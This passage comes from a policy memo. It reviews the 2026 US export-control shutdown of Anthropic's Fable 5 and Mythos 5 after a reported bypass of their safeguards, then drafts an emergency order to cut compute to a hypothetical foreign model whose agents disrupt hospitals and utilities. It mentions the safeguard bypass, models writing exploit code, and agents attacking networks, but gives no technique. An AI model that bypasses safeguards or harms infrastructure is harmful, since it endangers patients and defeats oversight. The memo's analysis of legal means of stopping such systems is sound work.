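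Anthropic's first statement did not mention that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. The company disclosed this on June 30 and said that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could do the same. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and saw the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained. Anthropic also says that researchers at Commerce's own testing center found its safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic is describing its own product, and outsiders cannot weigh its statements or Moussouris's against the government's evidence because Commerce did not publish any.

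House members told Lutnick in a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), that the directive appeared to be a significant new use of export-control powers. Its lack of specific findings caused practical problems. Customers could not tell how long the shutdown would last, and the company had to work out from a telephone call and someone else's report what it was supposed to repair. Operator F, too, can stop the agents only if it knows what the government has seen. Specific findings would tell it what to fix and give a judge something to review.

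### A return in stages

On June 26, Lutnick wrote that safeguards were now sufficient for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 without a license. He listed them in an annex, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The partners were US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, and the permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, presumably because the government could check a short list of known users.

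Lutnick lifted the rest of the controls on June 30. He said in a post on X that BIS had evaluated the remaining diversion risks and that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1. Bove (2026) called the settlement a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

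In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. By Anthropic's own measurements, the classifier blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupted harmless coding work more often. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to future models, quick notice of serious misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. These promises go well beyond the fault that Amazon reported. An IEEPA order would leave less room for such a bargain, because the President may use the Act's powers only against the declared threat. A court could ask why Operator F had to give the government free computing power before the order was lifted.

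In *The Law of Stop*, a law article on how legal systems halt dangerous machinery and software, Perez (2026) points out that this reopening happened in stages and was conditional on evidence, and that existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect reopening. The June 12 letter contained no plan for it. The stages emerged from two weeks of negotiation, during which the defenders of critical infrastructure went without a defensive tool. A hospital that depends on Model M can't wait that long, so the draft order needs its first exceptions on the day it is signed.

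### The argument that the directive was unlawful

Lutnick cited section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in certain countries.

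The main objection is that using a model is not an export. A Fable 5 user sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights or code, which stay on the server. BIS itself had taken this view of cloud software. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote access is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In a 2016 rule, it added that the mere possibility of access to a technology does not "release" it.

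Commerce's best answer is probably distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's replies to a huge number of questions. If users can extract a model's abilities this way, access begins to resemble a transfer. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by pointing to how the same regulations treat object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Showing object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The mere possibility of extraction is evidently not enough in that case.

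In January 2026 the House passed a bill that would give BIS power over remote access, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. This suggests that BIS lacked the power in June, though legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt.

Another objection is that the directive was too broad. The regulation Lutnick cited is about military intelligence in listed countries such as China and Russia, but the directive covered every foreign national, including a Canadian programmer with no military connection. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement based on that regulation unprecedented. Better evidence about the bypass would not have fixed either problem.

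### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose, California, took these arguments to the federal court in Washington, D.C., on June 23. The company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. It called its harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because, it said, it could never recover the ground it was losing to competitors.

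Legion alleged that the directive exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion also argued that the model and its output are informational materials, although Lutnick had not relied on IEEPA. That argument defeated the TikTok list, and lawyers who challenge a restriction on an AI model will evidently use it. The draft order rests on IEEPA, so it will face the argument more directly.

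Anthropic was not a party to Legion's lawsuit and kept negotiating. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on July 7 that Legion voluntarily dropped its claims after Commerce withdrew the directive. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". That question is still open because no judge ruled on any part of the case.

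The controls lasted 18 days, and Legion sued on the 11th day. In 2020, WeChat users got an injunction 29 days after filing suit. At that pace, a restriction as short as this one would end before a judge could block it. The draft order might have to last longer. Anthropic had a repair ready within two weeks, but Operator F may have none, and the government would then have to defend the order for months.

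### Export controls and IEEPA compared

| | Export controls | IEEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Commerce can send a letter to one company with no emergency, publication or interagency review | The President must first declare an emergency, and must report to Congress immediately after acting; prohibitions can bind at signature |
| Reach | Exports and releases to foreign nationals, even by a purely American company; use by Americans is outside, and so is remote access on BIS's earlier view | Dealings in property with a foreign interest, including services Americans buy or supply; informational materials are exempt |
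| Judicial review | The 2018 Act exempts decisions from review under the Administrative Procedure Act; a company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution | The same two arguments, plus Administrative Procedure Act claims against an agency's decisions, though not the President's own |
| Penalties | Civil: the greater of $300,000, before inflation adjustments, or twice the transaction's value; criminal: up to $1 million and 20 years; possible loss of export rights | Civil: the greater of $377,700 or twice the transaction's value; criminal: up to $1 million and 20 years |

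The penalties are similar enough that they should not affect the choice. Both can be heavy for a large company. BIS announced in February 2026 that the equipment maker Applied Materials would pay $252 million over export violations. Export controls have a real advantage in their exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act, in 50 U.S.C. 4821, which would have given the government an early reply to one of Legion's claims.

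For Model M, the choice between export controls and IEEPA depends on the direction of trade. The June directive kept foreigners away from an American model, while the draft order has to stop Americans from supplying a foreign operator and buying from it. To send Cloud C an "is informed" letter, BIS would have to treat Operator F's remote use of accelerators in the United States as an export, which is hard to reconcile with its own advisory opinions. IEEPA avoids that difficulty because the order can forbid Cloud C to perform the rental contract. Export controls fit Reseller R's copy of the weights better, since sending a file abroad is much closer to an ordinary export, if the rules cover weights at all.

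The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that IEEPA would have been an "even shakier" legal basis than export controls if the Treasury had used it against Anthropic. Two of its reasons are that IEEPA exempts informational materials and that the government designed Executive Order 13873 for technology entering the country, not leaving it. The exemption applies to Operator F, but the second reason does not, because Operator F's model comes from abroad. The essay adds that OFAC has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter. The draft order can make up for this by naming Operator F and letting the Treasury send Cloud C written instructions under the verbs "direct and compel".

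### An operator that refuses

Anthropic publicly disagreed with the directive but complied the same evening. It is an American company whose executives faced possible criminal charges, its other models stayed on sale, and it could expect to negotiate the return of the two models. Officials never had to switch off a machine or instruct the cloud companies that also offered Fable 5. The shutdown came less than five hours after the letter, which shows how fast a company can turn off its own product once it has decided to, but is little evidence of how fast a government could do it against the company's will.

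Operator F, which is abroad and owns accelerators there, might ignore a letter. Perez studied 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80% of them. In the incidents involving agents, people mostly lacked the technical ability to stop the system, not the legal authority. The figures are rough because two language models classified the incidents, but they are a reason not to expect too much from legal authority alone, including the authority in the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that a member of Congress introduced in July.

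When Anthropic would not withdraw the model voluntarily on the morning of June 12, the government could send the company its demand in writing. If Operator F refuses, the government has to send the demand to Cloud C and Reseller R, which can carry out at least part of the shutdown themselves.

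## Before signature: the emergency declaration and its findings

Cloud C and Reseller R have no duty to obey the draft order until the President has declared a national emergency and made the findings that IEEPA requires. Under 50 USC 1701, the President can use the Act's powers only against an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy, and the threat must have its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States".

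### Applying the test to Operator F

The Act does not define these terms. Criminals attack hospital networks so often that Operator F's lawyers could call another wave of outages ordinary. The findings therefore need to distinguish this wave by stating that a single model drives the agents, that they are disrupting many networks at once, and that the company that controls the model has not stopped them. Danger to patients is not on the statutory list, so the President has to explain in the order that failing hospitals and utilities threaten national security or the economy, which takes only one sentence.

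The foreign source is harder to show because the facts point both ways.

| Fact | Location | Effect on the foreign-source test |
|---|---|---|
| Operator F's managers decide who may use Model M and with what safeguards | Abroad | The best evidence of a foreign source |
| The 4,000 accelerators that Operator F owns | Abroad | Helps |
| The 8,000 accelerators that it rents from Cloud C | United States | Hurts, because two thirds of the compute is domestic |
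| Reseller R's copy of the weights | United States | Hurts if the agents run on that copy, though Operator F's 60% stake is a foreign link |
| The people who built the agents | Unknown | Helps if they are abroad, hurts if they are in the United States |
| The disrupted hospitals and utilities | United States | None; it shows whom the threat affects, not where it comes from |

An opponent would argue that Americans using American servers to run agents that attack American hospitals looks like a domestic crime, and that the nationality of the company that made the model does not obviously change this. The government would answer that the threat persists because of decisions made abroad, since Operator F could close the accounts or tighten the safeguards and has done neither. If the location of the servers settled the question, any foreign operator could avoid IEEPA by renting machines in Virginia.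 The words "substantial part" also allow for a threat that is partly domestic.

That answer is reasonable but untested. If investigators later traced every agent to a group in Ohio and found that all of them ran at Cloud C, the only foreign element left would be Operator F's control of the model. The finding should therefore rest on that control from the start and treat the servers abroad as supporting evidence. If the operator were also American, no foreign element would remain and the test would fail.

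### A new emergency or an existing one

Two emergencies already in force come close to covering the crisis. One is the cyber emergency declared in 2015 in Executive Order 13694, which President Trump continued for a year beyond April 1, 2026, in a Federal Register notice. The other is the technology emergency declared in 2019 in Executive Order 13873, which the White House's *Notice of May 11, 2026* (2026) continued for a year from May 15.

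The fastest step would be for the Treasury to designate Operator F under the cyber order's existing criteria, which requires no new presidential signature. The original criteria in the Federal Register required an attack that "significantly" compromised critical infrastructure services or disrupted a network. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* notes that a January 2025 order removed that threshold. The word remains in a separate criterion on unauthorized access. The rewritten criteria in the Federal Register (2025) also cover anyone who provides goods or services in support of an attack, which probably includes Operator F even if it intends no harm.

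This route has two problems. First, it applies only if the underlying attack originated abroad or was directed by people located abroad, which the government doesn't yet know. Second, designation would freeze Operator F's property but would not require Cloud C to switch anything off. The freeze would extend to Reseller R, because Operator F owns 60% of it. But the Treasury could not designate Reseller R for its own conduct, because President Trump's June 2025 order, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025), changed "any person" to "any foreign person" in the criteria. The White House said the change would prevent misuse of the sanctions against domestic political opponents, according to Defense One (2025).

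The President could instead sign a new order that takes "additional steps" under the cyber emergency and has its own criteria. President Biden did this in October 2023 with *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which called for American cloud providers to report on foreign customers who train large AI models. According to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the order's use of IEEPA was much less controversial than its use of the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial production. But record-keeping is a lighter burden than a shutdown. The declared threat would also still be "malicious cyber-enabled activities" with a foreign origin or foreign direction, and if the agents began breaking into hospital networks while pursuing a harmless task, it is doubtful that anyone acted maliciously.

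The technology emergency is a worse fit. The White House describes the threat as the unrestricted acquisition and use of certain foreign-linked technology, which can let others exploit weaknesses in the supply chain. A hospital that buys access to Model M fits that description, but Cloud C does not fit it well because it is selling compute to a foreigner. Many of the disrupted hospitals may never have bought anything from Operator F.

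Relying on an existing emergency would save very little time, since a new declaration takes only a few sentences in the same document. A new declaration has the political disadvantage of giving Congress something specific to vote against, but it also deprives challengers of a legal argument. Judges usually defer to a President's finding that an emergency exists, but section 1701(b) forbids using the powers "for any other purpose" than dealing with the declared threat. If the order relied on a declaration written in 2015 or 2019, a challenger could argue that the restrictions on Model M fall outside the threat it described.

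The draft order therefore declares a new emergency and does not cite the older ones. Citing the cyber emergency as a second basis would invite a dispute over whether the agents are malicious. The Treasury can still prepare a cyber designation as a fallback in case the logs show that the attackers are abroad.

### The bulk-power order as a model

The newest model for a declaration is an August 26, 2026 order on electricity grid equipment, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (Federal Register, 2026). The Federal Register numbers it 14421 but Baker McKenzie calls it Executive Order 14420, so citing it by title and date is safer. The order warns of digital backdoors in foreign equipment, a danger that the technology emergency arguably already covered, but President Trump still declared a new emergency.

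The draft order can follow the declaration's three steps. The declaration describes the danger, finds in the words of section 1701 that the danger meets the test, and declares an emergency "with respect to that threat". It then adds that the threat exists both in individual transactions and in transactions taken as a class. The government can use this wording to answer a customer who argues that its own purchase is harmless.

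Other parts of the order are less suitable for a crisis. It prohibits a transaction only after the Secretary of Energy makes findings about it, and gives the Secretary 120 days to publish any rules needed. It also describes the danger hypothetically, as foreign equipment that "might have digital backdoors". That may be enough for a rule about future purchases, but the judges in the 2020 app cases wanted specific evidence before letting the government shut down a service.

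The order also contains a cross-reference error. Section 3(a) lets the Secretary direct how companies end transactions "prohibited pursuant to section 1", but the prohibitions are in section 2. A court would probably read the reference as the President intended, but a similar error in the draft order could give Cloud C's lawyers a reason to wait for a correction while the agents kept running.

### The preamble and section 1

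The brackets mark facts that officials fill in on the day.

> Acting under the Constitution, section 301 of title 3 of the United States Code, the National Emergencies Act (50 U.S.C. 1601 et seq.) and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (50 U.S.C. 1701 et seq.), I find that:
>
> (a) Since [time and date], agents running on the artificial intelligence model called Model M have disrupted computer networks at [number] hospitals and [number] utilities in the United States. These disruptions endanger services on which the national defense and the economy depend.
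>
> (b) Operator F, a company organized and managed in [country], controls access to Model M. Its managers decide, outside the United States, who may use the model and under what safeguards.
>
> (c) At [time and date], the Government told Operator F about the attacks and asked it to stop them. The attacks have continued.
>
> (d) Closing individual accounts has not stopped the attacks because [reason].
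>
> **Section 1. National emergency.** (a) Model M is operating without reliable means of preventing such attacks. Its operation in this condition by Operator F, by companies that Operator F owns or controls, or by anyone who obtains the model from them is an unusual and extraordinary threat to the national security and economy of the United States. This threat has its source in substantial part outside the United States. I declare a national emergency to deal with this threat.
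>
> (b) The threat comes from the operation of Model M as a whole, including on machines in the United States. A transaction can contribute to the threat even if it would do no harm alone.
>
> (c) "Model M" means the model that Operator F offers under that name on the date of this order, every copy of its weights, and every version that anyone makes by altering or further training those weights. This emergency does not extend to any other artificial intelligence model.

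The opening lists statutes because the National Emergencies Act requires the President to specify the provisions of law that he or his officials will use. He can do so in the declaration or in another order, but doing so in the declaration avoids a gap between the two. Section 301 of title 3 allows him to delegate the work to the Treasury. The 2015 cyber order also cites an immigration law because that order barred designated people from entering the country, but the draft order does not need that law.

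Findings (a) to (d) are short so that officials can match each one to a document. If they can't fill in a bracket, they should remove that finding rather than reword it to avoid the gap. Finding (d) records the failure of a lesser measure in the order itself, where a judge will see it first.

Section 1(a) refers to "reliable means of preventing such attacks" because the agents might stop attacking for a night. If the declared threat were only the attacks in progress, Operator F could then argue that the emergency was over. The wording also specifies what the company has to fix. The section leaves out foreign policy, which Presidents usually include, because nothing in the scenario supports it and the statute requires only one of the three interests. It describes the threat's source as abroad "in substantial part", not "in whole", because the government knows that most of the accelerators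 are in the United States.

Limiting the emergency to one model leaves two gaps. If the agents' builders switch to another company's model, the President will need a new declaration. The definition also excludes a different model trained on Model M's answers, though it covers a renamed or retrained Model M. A declaration about dangerous AI in general would avoid both gaps, but thousands of companies would have to work out whether it applied to them, and the government would have to show that the threat from the whole field had a foreign source.

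### Who can be designated

The designation clause follows the declaration:

> **Sec. 2. Designation.** (a) I designate Operator F.
>
> (b) The Secretary of the Treasury, after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Commerce, may designate any foreign person who:
>
> (i) runs Model M or gives others access to it, has received written notice from the Government that agents are using that access to disrupt critical infrastructure in the United States, and fails to stop them;
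>
> (ii) knowingly supplies compute, money or technical services for the conduct described in paragraph (i); or
>
> (iii) acts for a designated person or is under its control.
>
> (c) Using Model M as an ordinary customer, studying it, or developing a different model is not a ground for designation.

Under the cyber order's main criterion, an activity must have the purpose of harming a network or involve such harm. The draft criterion in (b)(i) omits purpose because the government cannot tell in the first hours whether Operator F is hostile or incompetent. It depends on three facts that officials can prove: the company provided the access, it received a written notice, and the agents kept running. The draft also drops the requirement that the attackers be abroad and instead relies on the person who runs the model for the foreign link.

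Criterion (b)(ii) gives the order some influence outside the United States. When Operator F loses its 8,000 accelerators at Cloud C, it will look for replacements, perhaps from a cloud company in a third country. American law can't require that company to refuse, but designation could cut it off from American banks and suppliers. A company with other customers may decide Operator F's business is not worth that risk. The word "knowingly" protects a power company or landlord that doesn't know what the machines are doing.

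The criteria cover only foreign persons, as the cyber criteria have since June 2025. This does little to limit the draft order's reach. Under a long-standing OFAC rule, a company is blocked if blocked persons own 50% or more of it, even if nobody has designated it. Operator F owns 60% of Reseller R, so once the order blocks Operator F's property, Reseller R is blocked too.

A drafter should name the model instead of copying a technical definition. Biden's 2023 order, which President Trump has since revoked, defined a "dual-use foundation model" by its size, its training on broad data and its ability to perform tasks that pose serious risks. Such a definition can work for a reporting rule that companies have months to study, but in an emergency Cloud C would have to test its customers' models before it knew which ones to shut down.

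### Acting without warning

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking a person's property without due process, which normally means notice and a chance to respond beforehand. A foreign company with no property or presence in the United States generally can't claim this protection. Operator F probably can, because it has contracts and a subsidiary there, and Reseller R certainly can. Orders that block property therefore usually include a finding that advance notice would make the block ineffective. President Obama's 2015 cyber order bases that finding on how quickly people can move funds and other assets. The bulk-power order has no such finding, presumably because it doesn't freeze anyone's property.

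The draft order adapts the finding to AI:

> **Prior notice.** Some persons whose property this order restricts may have constitutional rights in the United States. A person who holds the weights of Model M can send a copy abroad within minutes and move agents and money just as quickly. Because notice before this order takes effect would defeat its purpose, I determine that the Government need not give it. The Secretary of the Treasury shall send each designated person a written statement of reasons within 3 days of designation.

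Officials can support this finding with arithmetic. If Model M's weights take up one terabyte, a 10-gigabit-per-second network link can move them in about 13 minutes. The last sentence of the clause is not standard, but it gives Operator F and Reseller R an early chance to answer the case against them, which makes the lack of advance notice easier to defend.

The clause is convincing only if the government acts consistently with it. The 2020 WeChat order had a similar finding, but its prohibitions didn't take effect until 45 days later. The request in finding (c) creates a smaller version of the same problem, because contacting Operator F may alert it. Officials should describe the attacks, ask the company to stop them and set a short deadline, without mentioning an order or the copy at Reseller R.

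An order can also take effect before the people who must obey it know about it. President Trump signed the bulk-power order on August 26, but the Office of the Federal Register filed it for public inspection on August 28 and published it on August 31. Until an order is filed, the government generally can't enforce it against someone who has no actual knowledge of it. Officials should therefore deliver signed copies to Cloud C and Reseller R within minutes of signature and record the time.

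### The evidence to assemble

| Evidence | What it has to show | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Incident logs | When each network failed, and that agents using Model M caused the failure | Hospitals, utilities, Cloud C |
| Attribution | Who controls Model M and, if possible, who directs the agents and from where | Company registers, the rental contract, account records, intelligence agencies |
| Independent technical assessment | That the agents depend on Model M, and that cutting its compute will stop or slow them when lesser measures will not | Government testers and an outside laboratory that doesn't compete with Operator F |
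| Unclassified summary | The main facts, in a few pages that Operator F, Congress and a judge can all read | Officials, working from the other three |

The government cannot use IEEPA to demand these records before the declaration, because the power to compel information under section 1702(a)(2) does not exist until then. It can only ask Cloud C for them. Another federal law lets a provider disclose customer data to the government if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure. Hospital outages should qualify. If Cloud C refuses, the government can seek a court order.

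Officials may not have all four items in the first hours. They should not advise the President to sign without logs that connect Model M to several specific outages, which are needed to prove that this model is a threat, and documents that prove where Operator F is organized and managed, which are needed to prove that the source is foreign. The identity of the agents' builders can wait, since the findings do not depend on it. The technical assessment can begin as a signed page from two or three experts and grow over the following days, as long as nobody later claims that the President had read the longer version before signing.

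The tip may come from a company with its own interests, as it did when Amazon reported on Fable 5. If a competitor of Operator F supplies the first logs, an outside laboratory should reproduce the result before signature.

### The report to Congress

Under 50 U.S.C. § 1621, the President must send the declaration to Congress immediately. Section 1703(b) of IEEPA separately requires a report on five points: the circumstances that make action necessary, why those circumstances amount to a threat that meets the section 1701 test, which powers the President will use and how, why the actions are necessary, and which foreign countries they target and why.

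Past reports have been brief. Biden's letter to the Speaker of the House about his 2023 AI order was dated the same day as the order and ran about a page. It described the threat in general terms and summarized the new record-keeping duties. Another White House letter, in *House Document 119-13*, explained the January 2025 changes to the cyber criteria by citing growing threats such as ransomware and intrusions into critical infrastructure.

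For an order that shuts down a service with 3,000 American customers, the letter should have a separate paragraph for each element and attach the unclassified summary. The fifth paragraph can state that the order targets a company, not a country. This may help with Operator F's home government, whose cooperation the United States needs to reach the 4,000 accelerators abroad. Intelligence sources can go in a classified annex, since the U.S. Code's *Section 1641* provides for sending emergency orders and rules to Congress confidentially where appropriate. Officials should write the letter alongside the order, because if they struggle to explain an element to Congress, the order probably contains a weak finding.

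## At signature: barring dealings with the operator and cutting off its compute

The first two sections of the draft order only declare the emergency and name Operator F. Section 3 bars dealings with the company, and section 4 cuts off its compute. Both take effect at signature.

> **Sec. 3. Dealings.** (a) I block all property of a designated person, and every interest it has in property, that is now or later in the United States or in the possession or control of a US person. Nobody may transfer, pay out, withdraw or otherwise deal in this property without a license.
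>
> (b) A company counts as a designated person if designated persons together own 50 percent or more of it, directly or indirectly.
>
> (c) No US person may supply money, goods, software or services to a designated person or for its benefit, or receive them from it. This covers paying for access to Model M, sending it requests, and distributing software that does either. It does not cover keeping, reading or sharing answers that Model M has already produced.
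>
> (d) No US person may approve, finance or assist a dealing by a foreign person that this order would forbid if a US person did it.
>
> (e) Nobody may evade this order, attempt or conspire to violate it, or cause someone else to violate it.
>
> (f) These prohibitions apply despite any earlier contract or permit.

### Full blocking or a list of banned transactions

Clause (a) imposes full blocking. The order could instead leave Operator F's property alone and forbid only listed transactions, such as renting it compute or signing up new customers. OFAC did something similar to several large Russian banks and energy companies in 2014. Americans could still trade with them but could not lend them money for longer than a set number of days.

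| | Full blocking | Listed transactions only |
|---|---|---|
| Property nobody has found yet | Frozen automatically | Free to move unless it fits an item on the list |
| A customer's payment already on its way | The bank holds it in a blocked account | The bank returns it to the customer |
| The 40 hospitals | Cut off unless a license is ready | Unaffected if the drafters leave them off the list |
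| Reseller R | Blocked, because Operator F owns 60% | Restricted only if the order extends the list to subsidiaries |
| Banks | Their screening software recognizes a blocked name | Staff have to compare each payment with the list |

A list would disrupt customers less and be easier to defend item by item. But writing one requires knowing what Operator F owns and who works with it, and officials don't know that on the first night. They would remember the 8,000 accelerators at Cloud C but could easily miss a storage account at another provider. Full blocking would also freeze any property they missed, and the Treasury can narrow the restrictions to a list once it knows more.

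The draft order therefore uses full blocking. The hospitals bear the main risk, because they lose their service if the license that protects them is even an hour late.

### Reseller R at 60% and at 45%

Clause (b) writes OFAC's 50 Percent Rule into the order. Under that rule, Operator F's 60% stake is enough to block Reseller R. The rule adds together the stakes of all blocked owners and applies through chains of companies. If Reseller R owned half of another company, the rule would cover that company too, even though Operator F's economic share in it would be only 30%.

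The rule applies to Reseller R even if the Treasury doesn't name it, but banks may not realize this because their software checks customers against the names on OFAC's list. The Treasury should add Reseller R to the list on the first day and explain why in a letter delivered with the signed order.

Suppose instead that Operator F owned 45%. The rule depends on ownership, not control, so Reseller R would not be blocked even if Operator F chose its whole board. Operator F could not sell its shares in Reseller R or collect dividends on them, and Reseller R, as a US person, could not pay Operator F or buy anything from it. But Reseller R would keep its bank accounts and staff, and it could continue selling access to its own copy of Model M unless the clause on weights prevented that.

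Section 2(b) covers only foreign persons, so the Treasury could not close this gap by designating Reseller R. It could instead designate another owner. If a foreign investor held 5% and had knowingly financed the agents' compute, designating that investor would bring the blocked stakes to exactly 50%.

The threshold also gives Operator F a reason to sell part of its stake in Reseller R. It owns 60%, so selling just over 10 percentage points would take Reseller R outside the rule. Once the order is signed, a sale requires a license and has no legal effect without one. Nothing prevents a sale before then, which is another reason for officials not to mention an order when they ask Operator F to stop the attacks.

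### Payments, subscriptions and apps

Suppose a hospital's monthly fee of $2,000 is on its way to Operator F when the President signs. The hospital's bank must put the money in a blocked, interest-bearing account and report it to OFAC within 10 business days. Operator F can't collect the money, and the hospital can't get it back without a license. Officials who call the hospitals that night should tell them to cancel automatic payments. If all 3,000 customers paid the same fee, the clause would keep $6 million a month from Operator F. That would pressure the company over several weeks but would not stop an agent that evening.

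Many customers use Model M through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests and receive answers. Clause (c) forbids the requests as well as the payments, because Operator F could otherwise keep its customers by waiving the fee. The ban on requests is the part of section 3 most open to challenge under the informational-materials exemption. The clause doesn't cover answers Model M has already given, which the exemption most clearly protects. For answers nobody has requested yet, the government can rely on the exclusion for material not yet created.

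App stores would have to remove Operator F's app and stop distributing updates, since offering and updating the app are services to a blocked company. Copies already on people's phones would remain, but they don't contain the model, so they work only while Operator F has accelerators to run it.

Clause (d) bars what sanctions lawyers call facilitation, which is a US person's help with a foreigner's transaction. On the second day, Operator F might ask the Irish subsidiary of another American cloud company for 2,000 accelerators. Clause (d) would stop managers at the American parent from approving the contract or lending engineers to carry it out. If the Irish managers decided alone, the clause would not apply, because a foreign subsidiary of an American company is not a US person. Section 4 therefore binds such subsidiaries directly.

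The evasion clause, (e), is for disguised dealings. A broker might open an account for Operator F under another name or divide a large rental among five providers so that none of them asks questions.

### Why freezing a server does not stop it

Blocking works well on a bank account because frozen money does nothing. But if everyone at Cloud C obeys section 3(a) by leaving Operator F's property alone, the accelerators keep running Model M and the agents keep attacking hospitals.

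Section 3(c) may not solve this. It requires Cloud C to stop running machines for Operator F, because that is a service, but switching off blocked machines or moving blocked files may require a license, and OFAC can take weeks to issue a specific one. Even stopping a job affects the property, because it erases the accelerators' working memory, including records of what the model was doing at that moment.

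The draft order removes this difficulty by ordering Cloud C to carry out the shutdown, since Cloud C can't violate the order by doing what it commands. The Treasury also issues a general license in the same minute so that people the command doesn't cover, such as a contractor who runs the network in Cloud C's building, can work on the shutdown. Operator F's engineers may be the most important of these people. If Operator F turns out to be willing but incompetent, its engineers probably know the fastest way to stop the agents, and nobody at Cloud C could work with them without a license.

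### Ordering Cloud C to act

> **Sec. 4. Compute.** (a) No US person, and no foreign company that a US person owns or controls, may provide computing services to a designated person or for its benefit.
>
> (b) "Computing services" means access, paid or free, to processors, storage, networks or other basic computing resources on which a customer can run software it chooses. The term includes dedicated and virtual machines, services that the provider manages, and access through a reseller.
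>
> (c) I direct and compel anyone bound by subsection (a) who provides these services to a designated person to disconnect that person's machines from all networks, revoke its credentials, stop its running jobs, and preserve its disks and logs, all within 2 hours of receiving this order. The provider shall report what it has done to the Secretary of the Treasury within 6 hours of receiving this order.
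>
> (d) A provider that has received no written notice about an account violates this section only if it knows or has reason to know that the account serves a designated person. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that the account does so.
>
> (e) This section applies except as a license permits.

A company might argue that section 4(c) goes too far because sanctions orders usually forbid actions rather than require them. The statute supports the government. The Supreme Court treated each of the statute's verbs as a separate power, so a judge can't easily read "direct and compel" to mean "prohibit".

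The same decision shows the risk of reading a verb too broadly. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the Court accepted that taxes can serve regulatory purposes but found no power to tax in the word "regulate". Section 4(c) therefore relies on the words that most plainly mean giving a command.

The command must also concern one of the dealings in the statute's second list, which includes the "withholding" of property and "exercising any right, power, or privilege with respect to" it. Cloud C withholds processing time that Operator F has rented when it stops Operator F's jobs, and it exercises a power over the account when it revokes credentials.

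The best precedent for ordering Cloud C to suspend the operator's accounts is *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). As part of the 1981 settlement of the Iran hostage crisis, President Carter had ordered American banks to transfer frozen Iranian assets to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and the Supreme Court held that IEEPA authorized the transfer. Like those banks, Cloud C would have to do something with blocked property on the President's instructions. The required act is also routine in both cases, since banks regularly transfer assets and cloud providers suspend the accounts of customers who don't pay.

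The legal support weakens as the order demands more work from Cloud C. Writing new software to separate the agents' copies of Model M from the hospitals' copies would be hard to describe as a dealing in Operator F's property, and it may also be beyond Cloud C's abilities. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for responding to dangerous AI models already in use, notes that a compute provider may be able to remove a model from use completely, but that only the developer can restrict certain features. Section 4(c) therefore requires a complete stop. The government can ask for more elaborate help, or pay for it, but should not compel it.

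Clause (a) is weaker where it covers foreign subsidiaries. Sanctions on Cuba and Iran already bind foreign companies that Americans own or control, but those sanctions do not rest on IEEPA alone. A subsidiary could argue that it is not "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", and its own government might agree. If a court struck out the coverage of foreign subsidiaries, the ban on Cloud C would still stand.

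### Defining the service

The definition in section 4(b) adapts one in Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed in January 2021 under the 2015 cyber emergency. That order directed Commerce to write rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Its definition covers basic computing resources on which customers can run their own software, including free trials, managed services, and virtual and dedicated machines. Operator F rents such resources from Cloud C. A hospital's subscription to Model M falls outside the definition because the hospital can't install its own software on the machines, so section 3 covers it instead.

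Commerce proposed the rules in January 2024. Providers would have had to collect a foreign customer's name, address, payment details and IP addresses, and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Commerce could have restricted or banned accounts held by particular foreign customers, or by customers in particular countries.

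The proposal, whose reporting duty came from the since-revoked 2023 AI order, does not appear to have become a final rule. Officials should check the *Federal Register* again before signature, because Cloud C would hold verified details of every foreign customer under a final rule. Without one, it might have only a billing address and a credit card number for some of them, which would make Operator F's secondary accounts harder to find.

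### Cloud C's first hours

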